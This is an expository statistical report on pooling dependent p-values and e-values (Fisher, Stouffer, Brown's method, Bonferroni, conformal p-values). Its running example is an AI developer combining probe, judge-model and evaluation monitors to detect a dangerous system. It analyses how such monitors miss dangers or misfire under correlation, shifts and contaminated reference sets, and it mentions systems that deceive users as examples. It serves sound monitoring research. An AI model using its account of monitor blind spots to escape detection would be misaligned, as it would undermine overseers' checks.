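# Combining evidence under unknown dependence: conservative p-value and e-value rules, and what they cost in power

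## The problem: several signals, one question, unknown dependence

Researchers often have several test results that bear on one question and need a single conclusion from them. A meta-analyst pools clinical trials of one drug. An AI developer looks at the output of several monitors and evaluations to judge whether a system is dangerous. A *combination rule* is a function that turns several such results into one. Choosing a rule would be easy if the results were independent, meaning that knowing one gave no information about the others, because the probabilities of independent events multiply. But tests of the same thing tend to share data, software or assumptions, and the dependence among them is often unknown (Hemerik, 2026, *Multiple Testing*). Multiplying as if the results were independent can then overstate the evidence by orders of magnitude.

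### The basic terms

A statistical test starts from a *null hypothesis*, the claim that the tester tries to refute. For a monitor that reads an AI system's transcripts, the null might be that the system is safe. A *p-value* is a number that, when the null is true, has probability at most α of being α or lower, for any α between 0 and 1. A safe system would therefore get a p-value of 0.03 or lower at most 3% of the time. The p-value is often misread as the probability that the system is safe. Before the test, the tester chooses a *level* α, the maximum probability of a false alarm they will accept. At a level of 0.05, the tester rejects the null if the p-value is 0.03 and retains it if the p-value is 0.07.

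The *false alarm rate* is the probability of rejecting a true null. It can be well below the ceiling set by the test's level, and statisticians call such a test conservative. For example, a test at the 5% level that flags two of every 100 safe systems has a false alarm rate of 2%. *Power* is the probability of rejecting a false null. A monitor that flags 60 of every 100 dangerous systems has a power of 60%.

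An *e-value* is a non-negative number whose expected value is at most 1 when the null is true. Large values count against the null. Ramdas and Wang (2025), in *Hypothesis Testing with E-values*, explain it as a bet in which a sceptic pays one dollar for a contract that returns E dollars once the data are in. If the null is true, the contract returns a dollar or less on average. The probability of a return of 20 dollars or more is then at most 1 in 20, because a higher probability would push the average above a dollar.

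Pooling several tests gives a test of the *global null*, the hypothesis that there is nothing for any of them to detect. This hypothesis is true, for example, when five monitors watch a harmless system. Hemerik points out that the global null is in a sense easier to reject than any single hypothesis inside it, because it is false if even one of those hypotheses is false. Pooling is attractive because five results that are unconvincing separately may be enough together to reject the global null, although the rejection doesn't show which of the monitors detected something real.

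How well pooling works depends on how many tests respond to the danger. Signals are *sparse* when few of the pooled tests respond and *dense* when most do. A system that deceives users only in one rare situation might trip one monitor in five, while a system that deceives them everywhere might trip all five. *Multiple Testing Framework for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Magesh, Veeravalli and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from image classification. It uses scores from several layers of a network to detect inputs on which the classifier's output should not be trusted. For a classifier trained on small photographs of objects, certain scores from layers 2, 3 and 5 helped to catch images from three of the unfamiliar datasets but were of little use against pictures of house numbers. Scores from layer 4 did better on the house numbers.

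The same authors give a toy case showing that no rule is best against every pattern of anomaly, even when the scores are independent. Two independent scores vary around zero under the null, and the rule adds them. If the anomaly moves one score up by a unit and the other down by a unit, the shifts cancel, and a test on the sum detects the anomaly no more often than it raises a false alarm. If the anomaly moves both scores up, testing the sum works better than testing the two scores separately.

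### What two error rates leave open

Suppose two monitors each raise a false alarm on 5% of safe systems. These rates do not determine how often both monitors raise a false alarm on the same safe system.

| How the monitors relate on safe systems | Both fire | At least one fires |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.25% | 9.75% |
| Identical | 5% | 5% |
| Mutually exclusive | never | 10% |

The identical case arises if one monitor is a relabelled copy of the other. The mutually exclusive case arises if, say, one monitor errs only on very long transcripts and the other only on very short ones. Statisticians call the separate error rates the *marginals* and the probabilities of each combination of results the *joint distribution*. Many joint distributions share the same marginals. Two marginals of 5% imply only that both monitors fire between 0% and 5% of the time, and that at least one fires between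 5% and 10% of the time.

When both monitors fire, the developer multiplies their one-in-20 probabilities and gets one in 400. If the monitors are identical, the true probability is still one in 20, so the developer has overstated the evidence twentyfold. Each additional identical monitor increases the error by another factor of 20, so five monitors give a product of about one in 3.2 million when the true probability is still one in 20.

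Dependence does not harm every rule in this way. Suppose a developer reacts whenever any of five monitors fires. On safe systems this happens 23% of the time if the monitors are independent, 25% if they are mutually exclusive and only 5% if they are identical. Independence is close to the worst case here, and strong positive dependence reduces false alarms. So whether dependence does harm is determined by the rule as much as by the signals.

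People assume independence mostly for convenience. *Aggregating multiple test results to improve medical decision-making* gives two reasons for the assumption in medicine. It simplifies the mathematics, and manufacturers typically do not report how their tests depend on one another.

### Two dependences, not one

The table above describes safe systems, where the null hypothesis holds. Dependence between the monitors on these systems governs the combined test's false alarm rate. That dependence can be quite different on dangerous systems, where it governs the test's power.

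Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues (2024) work through this distinction for two tests in *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests*. If a doctor diagnoses the disease when either test is positive, positive correlation between the tests among healthy patients reduces false alarms, and negative correlation among sick patients raises the share diagnosed. If the doctor requires both tests to be positive, these effects reverse.

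Power can vary widely with the dependence between monitors. Suppose each of two monitors catches 60% of dangerous systems. If they are independent on dangerous systems, a developer who reacts to either alarm catches 84% of those systems, and one who waits for both alarms catches 36%. If both monitors catch the same systems, each developer catches 60%. If the monitors never miss the same system, the first developer catches 100% and the second 20%. None of these figures depends on how the monitors behave on safe systems.

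*Aggregating multiple test results* gives the example of a PCR test for the COVID-19 virus and an antibody test for the same infection. Antibodies can take weeks to develop, and by then the PCR test is likely to be negative because the infection may have cleared. So among people who caught the virus, one test tends to be positive when the other is negative. This mechanism is absent in people who never caught the virus, so data on them would not reveal it.

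For AI systems, the dependence among signals is also easier to estimate on safe cases than on dangerous ones. A developer may have a stock of known-safe cases to estimate it from, but dangerous cases are scarcer, and the next one may be dangerous in a new way. Magesh and colleagues say that, for their own problem, no theoretical guarantee on power is possible without prior information about the possible anomalies. The guarantees in this literature therefore cover false alarms, and researchers compare power by simulation and experiment.

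### Five danger signals

This report uses one invented example throughout. A developer collects five *danger signals* on a new AI system. A danger signal is any test, monitor or evaluation result that bears on whether the system is dangerous. The five might be a probe of the model's internal activations, a judge model that reads its transcripts, and three behavioural evaluations. All five test the same null hypothesis, that the system behaves like the safe reference systems. Their p-values are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05, and they are one-sided, so only unusually high scores count as evidence of danger.

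Under the null, if the signals are independent, the probability that all five p-values are at or below their observed values is the product of those values, about one in 83 million. If nothing is known about the dependence, that probability can be anywhere from zero to 0.01, so the same five values could be overwhelming evidence or a one-in-a-hundred coincidence. Even under independence, the product is not a valid p-value, because a combination rule must also count other patterns that would have alarmed the developer just as much, such as the same five values in a different order.

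Each p-value comes from ranking the new system against known-safe cases. For the judge model, the developer computes a danger score for 99 known-safe cases and for the new system, counts the safe cases that score at least as high as the new system, adds one, and divides by 100. The p-value is 0.01 if no safe case scores that high and 0.05 if four do. With 99 reference cases, the five signals in the example correspond to zero, one, two, three and four such safe cases. The result is called a *conformal p-value*. It doesn't require a theory of how the scores are distributed, because a system that really is like the reference cases is equally likely to land at any of the 100 ranks. However, as *Conformal Prediction* (2020) sets out, a p-value from n reference cases cannot fall below 1/(n+1), so with 99 cases it is at least 0.01, however high the new system scores.

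Researchers already use this construction on language models. *Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing* (Li, Magesh and Veeravalli, 2025) computes several scores for each prompt, such as how much the model's repeated answers differ in meaning. It turns each score into a p-value by ranking it among scores from prompts that the model handled correctly, then flags the prompt if the pooled p-values reject the global null. *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (2024) tests a whole model instead of a single prompt. It feeds the same prompts to a baseline model and a new one, bets on a difference between their scores, and rejects the null when the accumulated winnings pass 1/α, which is 20 at the 5% level.

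The null hypothesis is that the new system behaves like the safe reference systems, which is a different claim from saying that it is safe. A harmless system may differ from older ones simply because it is larger or newer, and a low p-value would then be a correct finding of difference but a false alarm about danger. The ranking argument also requires the new case and the reference cases to be *exchangeable*, meaning that shuffling them would leave their joint distribution unchanged. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) bounds the damage when this fails, for the closely related problem of prediction intervals. The guarantee weakens by at most a weighted sum of distances, each of which measures how much the distribution of the data changes when the new case trades places with a reference case. The bound is reassuring if these distances are small, but it is hard to see how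 anyone would know whether they are for a new generation of AI models.

The reference set can also make the p-value too large. Suppose that five of the 99 "safe" cases are dangerous ones that nobody noticed, and that all five score higher than the new system. The p-value then can't be lower than 0.06, so the developer misses the danger at the 5% level. *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (2025) explains why such contamination tends to make standard conformal p-values conservative.

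The false alarm rate also depends on luck in drawing the reference set. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021) stress in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* that the conformal guarantee holds on average over all the reference sets a developer might have drawn. In practice, a developer uses only one. With 99 reference cases and a threshold of 0.05, the false alarm rate varies from set to set around 5%, with a standard deviation of about 2 percentage points. A developer with an unlucky set might have a rate of 7% or 8% for as long as the set stays in use.

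### Where the dependence comes from

The shared reference set is one source of dependence. If the reference scores happen to be low, every new case looks alarming at once. Bates and colleagues study a single score applied to many new cases and show that, under the null, any two of the p-values have a correlation of exactly 1/(n+2), where n is the number of reference cases. With 99 reference cases that is about 1%, but when there are many new cases, these small correlations add up over all the pairs. Fisher's rule treats the p-values as independent. At a nominal level of 5%, its false alarm rate is 20.5% when there are three new cases for every reference case and large numbers of both.

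The signals in the five-signal example are more closely linked, since all five scores describe one system. Magesh and colleagues also compute several scores on one input, and they call the resulting p-values highly dependent. An odd but harmless input can raise every score at once. Bates and colleagues had proved that their p-values satisfy a particular form of positive dependence under which some standard procedures remain valid, but Magesh and colleagues warn that this result does not carry over to several scores on one input. A developer combining the five signals therefore cannot rely on that result to assume positive dependence.

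Judge models also make signals dependent. Two signals that rely on the same judge share its mistakes, and using different judges helps less than one might hope. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimates that a panel of nine language-model judges is equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones, and *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) estimates about 3.5 for a panel of ten.

### Four answers

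Statisticians have developed four broad approaches to this problem. The oldest is to assume independence, as the rules of Fisher and Stouffer do, or to model the dependence and correct for it. A more cautious approach is to use a rule that is *valid under arbitrary dependence*, meaning that its false alarm guarantee holds however the inputs depend on each other. Bonferroni's correction and suitably scaled means of p-values are examples. The third approach is to use heavy-tailed rules such as the harmonic mean and the Cauchy combination, which give the smallest p-values so much weight that most forms of dependence change the result only slightly. The fourth is to use e-values, because an average of e-values is an e-value whatever the dependence.

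These answers differ on how much power is lost by guarding against every form of dependence. A rule that must hold in the worst case also loses power in ordinary cases, and the loss depends on whether the signals are sparse or dense. The answers also differ in how well they work on actual signals about AI systems, where the dependence is strong and poorly understood. All four aim to control the false alarm rate, but a developer who fears that a system is dangerous may have more to lose from a missed alarm, so there is also a question of which error the guarantee should limit.

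## Assume independence, or model the dependence: Fisher, Stouffer and their corrections

The oldest approach assumes that the signals are independent, or estimates their dependence and corrects for it. Its appeal is its power. Suppose five independent monitors give normally distributed scores, and a dangerous system scores 1.5 standard deviations higher on each than a safe one. A developer who works at the 1% level and looks only at the most alarming monitor needs a p-value of 0.002 or less, because five monitors give five chances of a false alarm. This method catches 36% of dangerous systems, while adding up the five scores catches 85% at the same level.

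### Two ways of adding up evidence

Fisher's rule, which the statistician R. A. Fisher set out in his textbook *Statistical Methods for Research Workers*, adds logarithms. Under the null, an exact p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The probability that −2 ln p exceeds some number x is therefore the probability that p falls below e^(−x/2), which is simply e^(−x/2). That is the chi-square distribution with 2 degrees of freedom. Independent chi-square variables add up to another chi-square variable, and so do their degrees of freedom, so for K independent p-values

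−2 Σ ln pᵢ follows a chi-square distribution with 2K degrees of freedom.

The mean of this distribution is 2K, so five signals on a safe system give about 10 on average. The five p-values in the running example (0.01 to 0.05) give 36.5. A chi-square variable with 10 degrees of freedom is at least that large with probability 7×10⁻⁵, or about 1 in 14,000.

Fisher's rule adjusts the raw product of the five p-values, one in 83 million, to account for all the other sets of five p-values whose product is at least as small. If the product is c and L = −ln c, the combined p-value for five signals is c × (1 + L + L²/2 + L³/6 + L⁴/24). Here the sum in brackets is about 5,800, so the combined p-value is about 5,800 times the raw product.

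Chen, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Trade-off between validity and efficiency of merging p-values under arbitrary dependence*, treat Fisher's rule as a threshold on the geometric mean of the p-values. For five independent p-values at the 1% level, that threshold is 0.098, so five p-values of 0.09 are enough to reject the global null, even though one alone would usually be considered weak evidence.

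Stouffer's rule comes from a 1949 study of American soldiers by Samuel Stouffer and colleagues. It converts each p-value into a *z-score*, the point that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability p. A p-value of 0.05 becomes 1.64, and one of 0.01 becomes 2.33. Under the null, each z-score has mean 0 and variance 1. If the K scores are independent, their sum has variance K, so Σz/√K is also standard normal. In the example, the z-scores add up to 9.66. Dividing by √5 gives 4.32, which corresponds to a combined p-value of about 8×10⁻⁶.

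Stouffer's figure is nine times smaller than Fisher's because the five signals agree, and Stouffer's rule gives a smaller p-value when signals agree. A single dissenting signal, however, affects Stouffer's rule more than Fisher's. Owen (2009), in *Karl Pearson's meta-analysis revisited*, points out that under Fisher's rule, once some of the p-values are small enough to pass the threshold, the remaining ones cannot undo the rejection. Under Stouffer's rule, a large enough negative z-score can cancel any finite sum. If the fifth p-value in the example changes from 0.05 to 0.99, Fisher's rule gives 0.0007 and Stouffer's gives 0.0055. The problem is worse with conformal p-values, because a system that scores below every reference case on one monitor gets a p-value of exactly 1. This corresponds to a z-score of minus infinity, which cancels the evidence from the other four monitors unless the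 developer caps it.

### The best rule depends on the danger

Statisticians have not agreed on a single rule, and Allan Birnbaum showed in 1954 why they could not. As Owen recounts, Birnbaum required only that a rule that rejects the null for some set of p-values must also reject it when any of them are smaller. He proved that every such rule is most powerful against some alternative in which the p-values are independent and small values are likelier than large ones, or against a mixture of such alternatives. All these rules are therefore *admissible*, meaning that no other rule at the same level does at least as well everywhere and better somewhere.

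This condition is weak, since even a rule that uses only the largest p-value meets it. Birnbaum's second condition is stricter and applies to test statistics from a common class of distributions that includes the normal. A rule that retains the null at two points must also retain it everywhere on the line between them. The largest-p-value rule fails this condition because it retains the null for z-scores of (10, 0) and (0, 10), where one monitor's z-score is 0, but rejects it at the midpoint (5, 5). Fisher's and Stouffer's rules both meet the condition when the scores are independent and normal.

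Choosing between the remaining rules requires specifying how the p-values behave under the alternative. Heard and Rubin-Delanchy (2017), in *Choosing Between Methods of Combining p-values*, rewrite each rule as a likelihood-ratio test, which compares how probable the data are under the alternative and under the null. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, this test is the most powerful when both hypotheses are fully specified. Every p-value has density 1 under the null, so the ratio depends only on the density under the alternative. If that density is proportional to p^(a−1), with a between 0 and 1, the logarithm of the ratio is a constant plus (1−a) times −Σ ln p, and Fisher's rule is optimal. If the alternative instead raises every normal score by the same amount μ, the logarithm is a constant plus μΣz, and Stouffer's rule is optimal.

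Their rule of thumb is therefore to use Fisher's rule for positive measurements that grow under the alternative, such as waiting times, and Stouffer's for roughly normal ones. The choice can matter a good deal. In their simulations with F-statistics (ratios of variances), Fisher's rule worked well when the statistics were larger than the null predicted and poorly when they were smaller. *Annotated Bibliography of Some Papers on Combining Significances or p-values* (2007) records that Koziol and Perlman found it difficult in 1978 to recommend Stouffer's rule "in any circumstance", although psychologists used it widely. The rule of thumb may explain this disagreement, because Koziol and Perlman had studied chi-square statistics, which are positive.

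Both optimality results assume that every monitor responds to the danger in the same way, so they apply to dense signals. Heard and Rubin-Delanchy call the rule that uses only the smallest p-value very difficult to justify in practice, which seems too harsh. Suppose that one of five monitors responds, by three standard deviations, and nobody knows in advance which one. At the 1% level, adding the z-scores catches 16% of dangerous systems, while using the smallest p-value catches 55%.

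In 1973, Littell and Folks gave another reason to make Fisher's rule the default. *On p-value combination of independent and frequent signals* (Fang, Chang and Tseng, 2022) restates their set-up, in which the number of independent tests is fixed and the sample size n behind each test grows. The p-value of a test that detects an effect then shrinks roughly like e^(−nc/2), where c is the test's *exact slope*. Doubling the slope halves the data needed to reach a given tiny p-value. Because Fisher's rule adds logarithms, its slope is the sum of the individual slopes, and no rule can have a larger one.

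By the same reasoning, when K tests have equal amounts of data, Stouffer's slope is (Σ√c)²/K, and the smallest p-value has the slope of the test with the largest slope. If five tests all have slope c, Fisher and Stouffer both have slope 5c and the smallest p-value has slope c. If only one test has slope c and the other four have slope zero, Fisher and the smallest p-value both have slope c, and Stouffer has slope c/5. In the limit, Fisher's rule therefore matches the better of the other two in both cases.

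However, Fisher's rule can perform worse away from that limit. In simulations with 10 to 80 independent p-values, Fang and colleagues found that it was the best of the rules they tried when more than half of the tests carried a signal. When fewer than about 30% did, it did clearly worse than variants that concentrate on the smaller p-values. They saw the same pattern when they looked for genes whose activity changes with age across 16 mouse tissues. Fisher's rule found 576 genes and one such variant found 452, but the 73 genes that only the variant found tended to change in fewer tissues. A developer with 99 reference cases also never approaches the limit, because conformal p-values then cannot fall below 0.01.

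### What correlation does to the sum

Everything so far assumes independence. The variance of a sum is the sum of the variances plus the covariance of every ordered pair. K z-scores contribute a variance of 1 each, and if every pair has correlation ρ, the K(K−1) ordered pairs contribute ρ each. Therefore

Var(Σz) = K + K(K−1)ρ.

The sum of five independent scores has variance 5 and standard deviation 2.24. If each pair of scores has correlation 0.5, the variance is 5 + 20 × 0.5 = 15 and the standard deviation is 3.87. A developer who uses Stouffer's rule at the 1% level assumes independence and rejects when the sum passes 2.33 × 2.24 = 5.20. With the correlation, that threshold is only 1.34 standard deviations, and a safe system exceeds it 9% of the time. In the running example, the observed sum of 9.66 is 2.49 standard deviations, so the correct combined p-value is 0.006. Stouffer's rule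 gives 8×10⁻⁶, which is about 800 times too small.

| Correlation between each pair | Variance of the sum | False alarm rate of a nominal 1% Stouffer test | Correct p-value in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 1.0% | 0.000008 |
| 0.1 | 7 | 2.5% | 0.00013 |
| 0.2 | 9 | 4.1% | 0.0006 |
| 0.5 | 15 | 9.0% | 0.006 |
| 0.9 | 23 | 13.9% | 0.022 |

The second row is perhaps the most worrying, because few people would notice a correlation of 0.1, yet it is enough to shrink the p-value sixteenfold. The inflation in the false alarm rate is also worse at stricter levels. With a correlation of 0.5, the rate is about three times the nominal level at 5%, nine times at 1% and 37 times at 0.1%. Negative correlation makes the test too conservative. At −0.1, the nominal 1% test raises false alarms only 0.13% of the time, so the developer loses power unnecessarily.

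Fisher's rule has the same problem, though it is somewhat less severe. If the five monitors are copies of one another, a nominal 1% test has a false alarm rate of 9.8% under Fisher's rule and 14.9% under Stouffer's.

Correlation also reduces the power of pooling, even after the developer has corrected for it. If all K signals respond equally and each pair has correlation ρ, they are equivalent to K/(1 + (K−1)ρ) independent signals. With a correlation of 0.5, five signals are equivalent to 1.7 independent ones, and adding more monitors can never raise that above two. Suppose the monitors used by the developers at the start of this section have a correlation of 0.5 on dangerous systems as well as safe ones. The developer who adds the scores, with the right variance, now catches 35% of dangerous systems instead of 85%. The one who looks at the most alarming monitor catches about 25% instead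 of 36%. Adding the scores still catches more, but most of its advantage came from the monitors' independence.

### Correcting the sum

To estimate the correlation, the developer needs a set of safe cases that all five monitors have scored. The five p-values alone are not enough. Chen and colleagues observe that independence is often very difficult or impossible to verify when only one set of p-values is available.

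With such a stock of safe cases, the simplest repair is a correlation-adjusted version of Stouffer's rule, which statisticians call Strube's method. The developer converts the monitors' scores on the safe cases to z-scores, estimates the correlation of each pair, and divides Σz by the square root of K plus twice the sum of the pairwise correlations. Only the average correlation matters, and the combined p-value is not very sensitive to errors in it. If the true average in the example is 0.4 or 0.6 instead of 0.5, the combined p-value is 0.004 or 0.010 instead of 0.006. The method also needs the z-scores to be *jointly* normal, so that their sum is normal, and joint normality does not follow from each of the five scores being normal.

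Brown's method does the same for Fisher's rule. Write T for −2Σ ln p. Dependence does not change the mean of T, which stays at 2K, but it does change the variance, which becomes 4K plus twice the sum of the pairwise covariances of the terms −2 ln p. Brown's idea was to approximate the distribution of T by a chi-square variable with f degrees of freedom, stretched by a factor c. Such a variable has mean cf and variance 2c²f, and matching these to T gives

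c = Var(T) / (2 × mean) and f = 2 × mean² / Var(T).

The developer then compares T/c with a chi-square distribution with f degrees of freedom. Under independence, c = 1 and f = 2K, so the method reduces to Fisher's rule.

It remains to find the covariances. Kost and McDermott computed them numerically for pairs of normal scores with known correlations and fitted a curve. Zhang and Wu (2020), in *Accurate p-Value Calculation for Generalized Fisher's Combination Tests Under Dependence*, give their formula for one-sided p-values:

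Cov ≈ 3.263ρ + 0.710ρ² + 0.027ρ³.

A correlation of 0.5 yields a covariance of 1.81. In the example, the variance of T is then 20 + 20 × 1.81 = 56.2, which makes c equal to 2.81 and f equal to 3.56. Dividing the observed 36.5 by c gives 13.0, and the combined p-value is 0.008, close to the 0.006 from the adjusted Stouffer rule. Zhang and Wu later derived the covariances exactly and found that the fitted coefficients were right to three decimal places, so refining them further would improve the method little. Two-sided p-values need a different formula, which gives a covariance of only about 0.98 at a correlation of 0.5.

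These corrections have a good record in genetics, where neighbouring variants of a gene are correlated. Cinar and Viechtbauer (2022), in *A Comparison of Methods for Gene-Based Testing That Account for Linkage Disequilibrium*, took genetic data on 102 people, assigned disease status at random so that the null was true, and tested each of 30,910 genes 1,000 times at the 5% level. Fisher's and Stouffer's rules gave too many false positives, sometimes far too many. Brown's method for two-sided p-values had an average false-positive rate of 5%, as intended, and varied least from gene to gene, while the rate for Strube's method was slightly too high. Cinar and Viechtbauer also tried replacing K with an "effective number" of independent tests, estimated in four ways. None of the four brought either Fisher's or Stouffer's rule close enough to 5%, which is a reason for caution about plugging in a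 figure like the previous section's 2.2 effective judges.

A pooled test can keep its advantage after correction for dependence. For one gene with 23 variants, Cinar and Viechtbauer obtained a p-value of 0.068 by applying Bonferroni's correction to the smallest p-value, and 0.001 by using Brown's method. Nobody knows whether that gene has an effect, but in their simulations of genes with an effect, Brown's method usually had somewhat more power than Bonferroni's.

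The same corrections apply when the dependence comes from shared data. *Uncovering Oncogenic Mechanisms of Tumor Suppressor Genes in Breast Cancer Multi-Omics Data* describes p-values that were correlated because the studies all used the same normal tissue as a control, much as the five danger signals share one set of safe cases. The paper uses a version of Brown's method that estimates the covariances from the data without the normal formula.

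### Calibrating the combined score directly

A developer with enough safe cases can skip the formulas and estimate how often a safe case produces a combined score as high as the new system's. The developer splits the safe cases into two groups and uses the first to turn each monitor's score into a p-value. They then compute the combined score, for example −2Σ ln p, for the new system and for every case in the second group. Ranking the new system's combined score against those of the second group gives a conformal p-value for the combined score.

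The calculation keeps each safe case's five scores together, so the comparison already reflects any dependence among the scores on safe cases. The developer need not know the correlations or assume a normal distribution. The split lets the calculation treat the new system and the second group the same way, as the ranking argument requires.

The combined p-value now has limited resolution, because the floor on conformal p-values applies to it too. To report the 0.006 of the running example, the developer would need about 160 cases in the second group, and to report 0.0001 they would need 9,999. If independence is assumed, Fisher's rule combines five conformal p-values of 0.01 into about one in 700,000, but the extra precision comes entirely from that assumption.

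Geneticists face a similar problem and often solve it by shuffling which people are labelled as patients, which breaks any real association but preserves the correlations among variants. This requires the raw data and a lot of computing. Cinar and Viechtbauer therefore simulated z-scores from a joint normal distribution with the estimated correlations. In their tests, this also gave false alarm rates reasonably close to 5%. Simulation also allows unlimited resolution, but it reintroduces the normality assumption.

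### Do correlations from safe cases hold up in the tail?

A correlation measures how scores move together across all the safe cases, most of which are unremarkable. False alarms at a strict level are rare, so the correlation may be a poor guide to them.

Zhang and Wu tested Brown's method on normal scores with many patterns of correlation. It was accurate at the 5% level but raised clearly too many false alarms at 0.1%. At 2.5 in a million, the false alarm rate was at least ten times too high in more than a quarter of the settings, and as much as 200 times too high in the worst. Geneticists need such strict levels because they test some 20,000 genes at once, and a developer who runs pooled monitors over every transcript would need them too. The error came from the method's stretched chi-square distribution, which has the right mean and variance but too thin a tail. The scores were normal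 and the covariances accurate, so the correlations did not cause it.

Zhang and Wu's own method also uses the skewness and kurtosis of T, which describe its tail better. Its false alarm rate stayed close to the intended rate at every level they tried. The method remained fairly accurate even with scores from a heavier-tailed distribution, where its false alarm rate at the strictest level was at most about twice the intended rate. In that test, though, they obtained the moments by simulating the true distribution. A developer with 99 safe cases would have to estimate the moments from those cases, and skewness and kurtosis depend heavily on the few most extreme ones.

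A worse error is possible even when the adjusted Stouffer rule uses the correct correlation. Suppose the five monitors are independent on 99% of safe cases, and the other 1% are odd but harmless cases that raise all five scores by about four standard deviations. Each monitor's p-value can be perfectly calibrated across this mixture, with a correlation of only about 0.07 between any two z-scores. On a typical odd case, each p-value is about 0.005, and the adjusted Stouffer rule combines them to about 2 in 10 million. But more than one safe case in 200 produces a combined score at least that high, so the combined p-value is too small by a factor of tens of thousands. A sample of 99 safe cases has a 37% chance of containing no odd cases, and the monitors would then look independent.

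Direct calibration is much safer here because its resolution is poor. With 99 cases, the smallest p-value it can give is 0.01, so a lack of data about rare cases cannot produce a tiny one.

Errors in the separate p-values can do similar harm. Yang and Xue (2026), in *Asymptotic Theory for Combining Dependent p-Values for Global Hypothesis Testing*, stress that an approximation error that is small in absolute terms can be large relative to the tiny probability it distorts. In one of their examples, scores exceed x with probability x^(−α) but are converted to p-values as if they were normal. With α = 3, a score of 4 has a true p-value of 0.016 but a normal one of 0.00003, a 500-fold error that remains even if the scores are independent. Conformal p-values avoid this particular mistake because they rank each score against safe cases, which is a good reason to prefer them as inputs.

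### Do they survive a shift in the inputs?

All of these corrections assume that future safe cases will resemble past ones. *Combine and Conquer* (Dadalto, Alberge and colleagues, 2024), which uses Brown's method to pool 14 detectors of unfamiliar images, notes that real data also undergo harmless shifts. Its experiments measure how well the pooled score picks out shifted images, but not how often a harmless shift would cause a false alarm.

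A rough calculation suggests that pooling makes this problem worse. Suppose users start to write longer prompts, and every monitor's score on safe cases rises by half a standard deviation. A threshold set for a 1% false alarm rate now gives a rate of 3.4% for a single monitor and 11% for Stouffer's rule on five independent monitors. If the monitors have a correlation of 0.5 and the rule uses the correct variance, the pooled rate is 4.6%. Pooling was attractive because it adds many small shifts into a large one, but it does this for harmless shifts as well as dangerous ones.

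The correlations can also shift. If a developer calibrated the adjusted Stouffer rule when the average correlation was 0.2, and the monitors now have a correlation of 0.5, the false alarm rate is 3.6% at a nominal 1%. That error is tolerable compared with the ninefold one from ignoring correlation altogether, so for routine monitoring at levels of 1% or 5% it would be reasonable to use the estimated correlation rather than assume independence. *Directional integration and pathway enrichment analysis for multi-omics data* gives much the same advice for biological datasets, where some dependence is very likely.

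Recalibrating on fresh cases would fix both kinds of shift, but the developer must know that those cases are safe. For a new generation of models, no such cases exist until someone has established by other means that some of the new systems are harmless.

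## Guarantee validity under every dependence: Bonferroni, order statistics and scaled means

The corrections in the previous section need an estimate of the dependence between the signals, which some statisticians would rather do without. Vovk, Wang and Wang (2021), in *Admissible ways of merging p-values under arbitrary dependence*, point out that a rule built on independence tests two claims at once: that the null hypothesis is true, and that the p-values are independent. A tiny combined p-value is evidence that at least one claim is false, but we can't tell which from a single set of p-values. If five copies of one monitor each give a p-value of 0.05, Fisher's rule combines them to 0.0009, which is good evidence that the monitors are not independent but poor evidence that the system is dangerous.

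Wang (2024), in *Combining p-values under dependence and optimal transport*, adds that p-values now often come from overlapping experiments or different algorithms, and quotes the statistician Bradley Efron, who called independence among p-values "usually an unrealistic assumption".

This argument is strongest when only the p-values are available. A developer with 99 safe cases that every monitor has scored would soon notice if two monitors were copies. But at strict levels, false alarms come from rare cases that a sample of 99 may not contain. The origin of the evidence matters too. Vovk and colleagues recall I. J. Good's 1958 distinction between tests in parallel, which use the same evidence, and tests in series, which use separate evidence. Independence may be a fair assumption for tests in series, such as trials of one drug on different patients, but the five danger signals all describe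 one system, so they are tests in parallel.

The rules below need only one assumption, that each p-value is valid by itself.

### Bonferroni's correction

Bonferroni's correction multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of tests, K. Equivalently, a developer who works at level α rejects the null if any p-value is at or below α/K. The proof is short. The probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities, because the sum counts any overlap more than once. This is the *union bound*. Under the null, each p-value is at or below α/K with probability at most α/K, so

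P(at least one pᵢ ≤ α/K) ≤ K × α/K = α.

The argument does not use the joint distribution. For five signals at the 5% level, the threshold is 0.01. The smallest p-value in the running example equals this threshold, so the combined p-value is 5 × 0.01 = 0.05.

The union bound is exact when the events never overlap. For example, suppose K equally spaced points lie on a circle of circumference 1, the circle is spun at random, and each point's clockwise distance from a fixed origin is a p-value. Each p-value is uniform between 0 and 1, so each is valid. But the smallest is always uniform between 0 and 1/K, so Bonferroni's false alarm rate is exactly α at every level α, and no multiplier smaller than K would be valid. Monitors that raise false alarms on different kinds of safe system come close to this pattern.

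Independent monitors need almost as strict a correction as the worst case. Five independent monitors, each with a threshold of 0.01, together raise a false alarm on 4.9% of safe systems, so Bonferroni's correction uses nearly all of the 5% allowance. Five identical monitors raise a false alarm on only 1%. If they all give a p-value of 0.01, the right combined p-value is 0.01, but Bonferroni's is 0.05.

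This caution is useful in the odd but harmless cases where the adjusted Stouffer rule failed in the previous section. In a typical case with five p-values of about 0.005, Bonferroni's correction gives 0.025, which is about five times too large but does not overstate the evidence.

None of these rules protects against p-values that are individually wrong. If every monitor's score on safe systems drifts up by half a standard deviation, a nominal 1% Bonferroni test on five normal scores can have a false alarm rate of up to 4.4%. That is still well below the 11% that the same drift produces for Stouffer's rule on five independent monitors.

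Conformal p-values from 99 reference cases can't fall below 0.01, so Bonferroni's value for five monitors can't fall below 0.05. The running example already reaches this minimum. Rejecting at the 1% level would take a p-value of 0.002, which requires at least 499 reference cases. Adding monitors without adding reference cases raises the minimum. With six monitors it is 0.06, so no result can lead to a rejection at the 5% level.

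### Order statistics: Rüger, Hommel and Simes

Bonferroni's correction ignores everything except the smallest p-value. In 1978 Bernhard Rüger extended it to the others. Write p₍ₖ₎ for the k-th smallest p-value. For any k chosen in advance, Rüger's rule gives the combined p-value

(K/k) × p₍ₖ₎.

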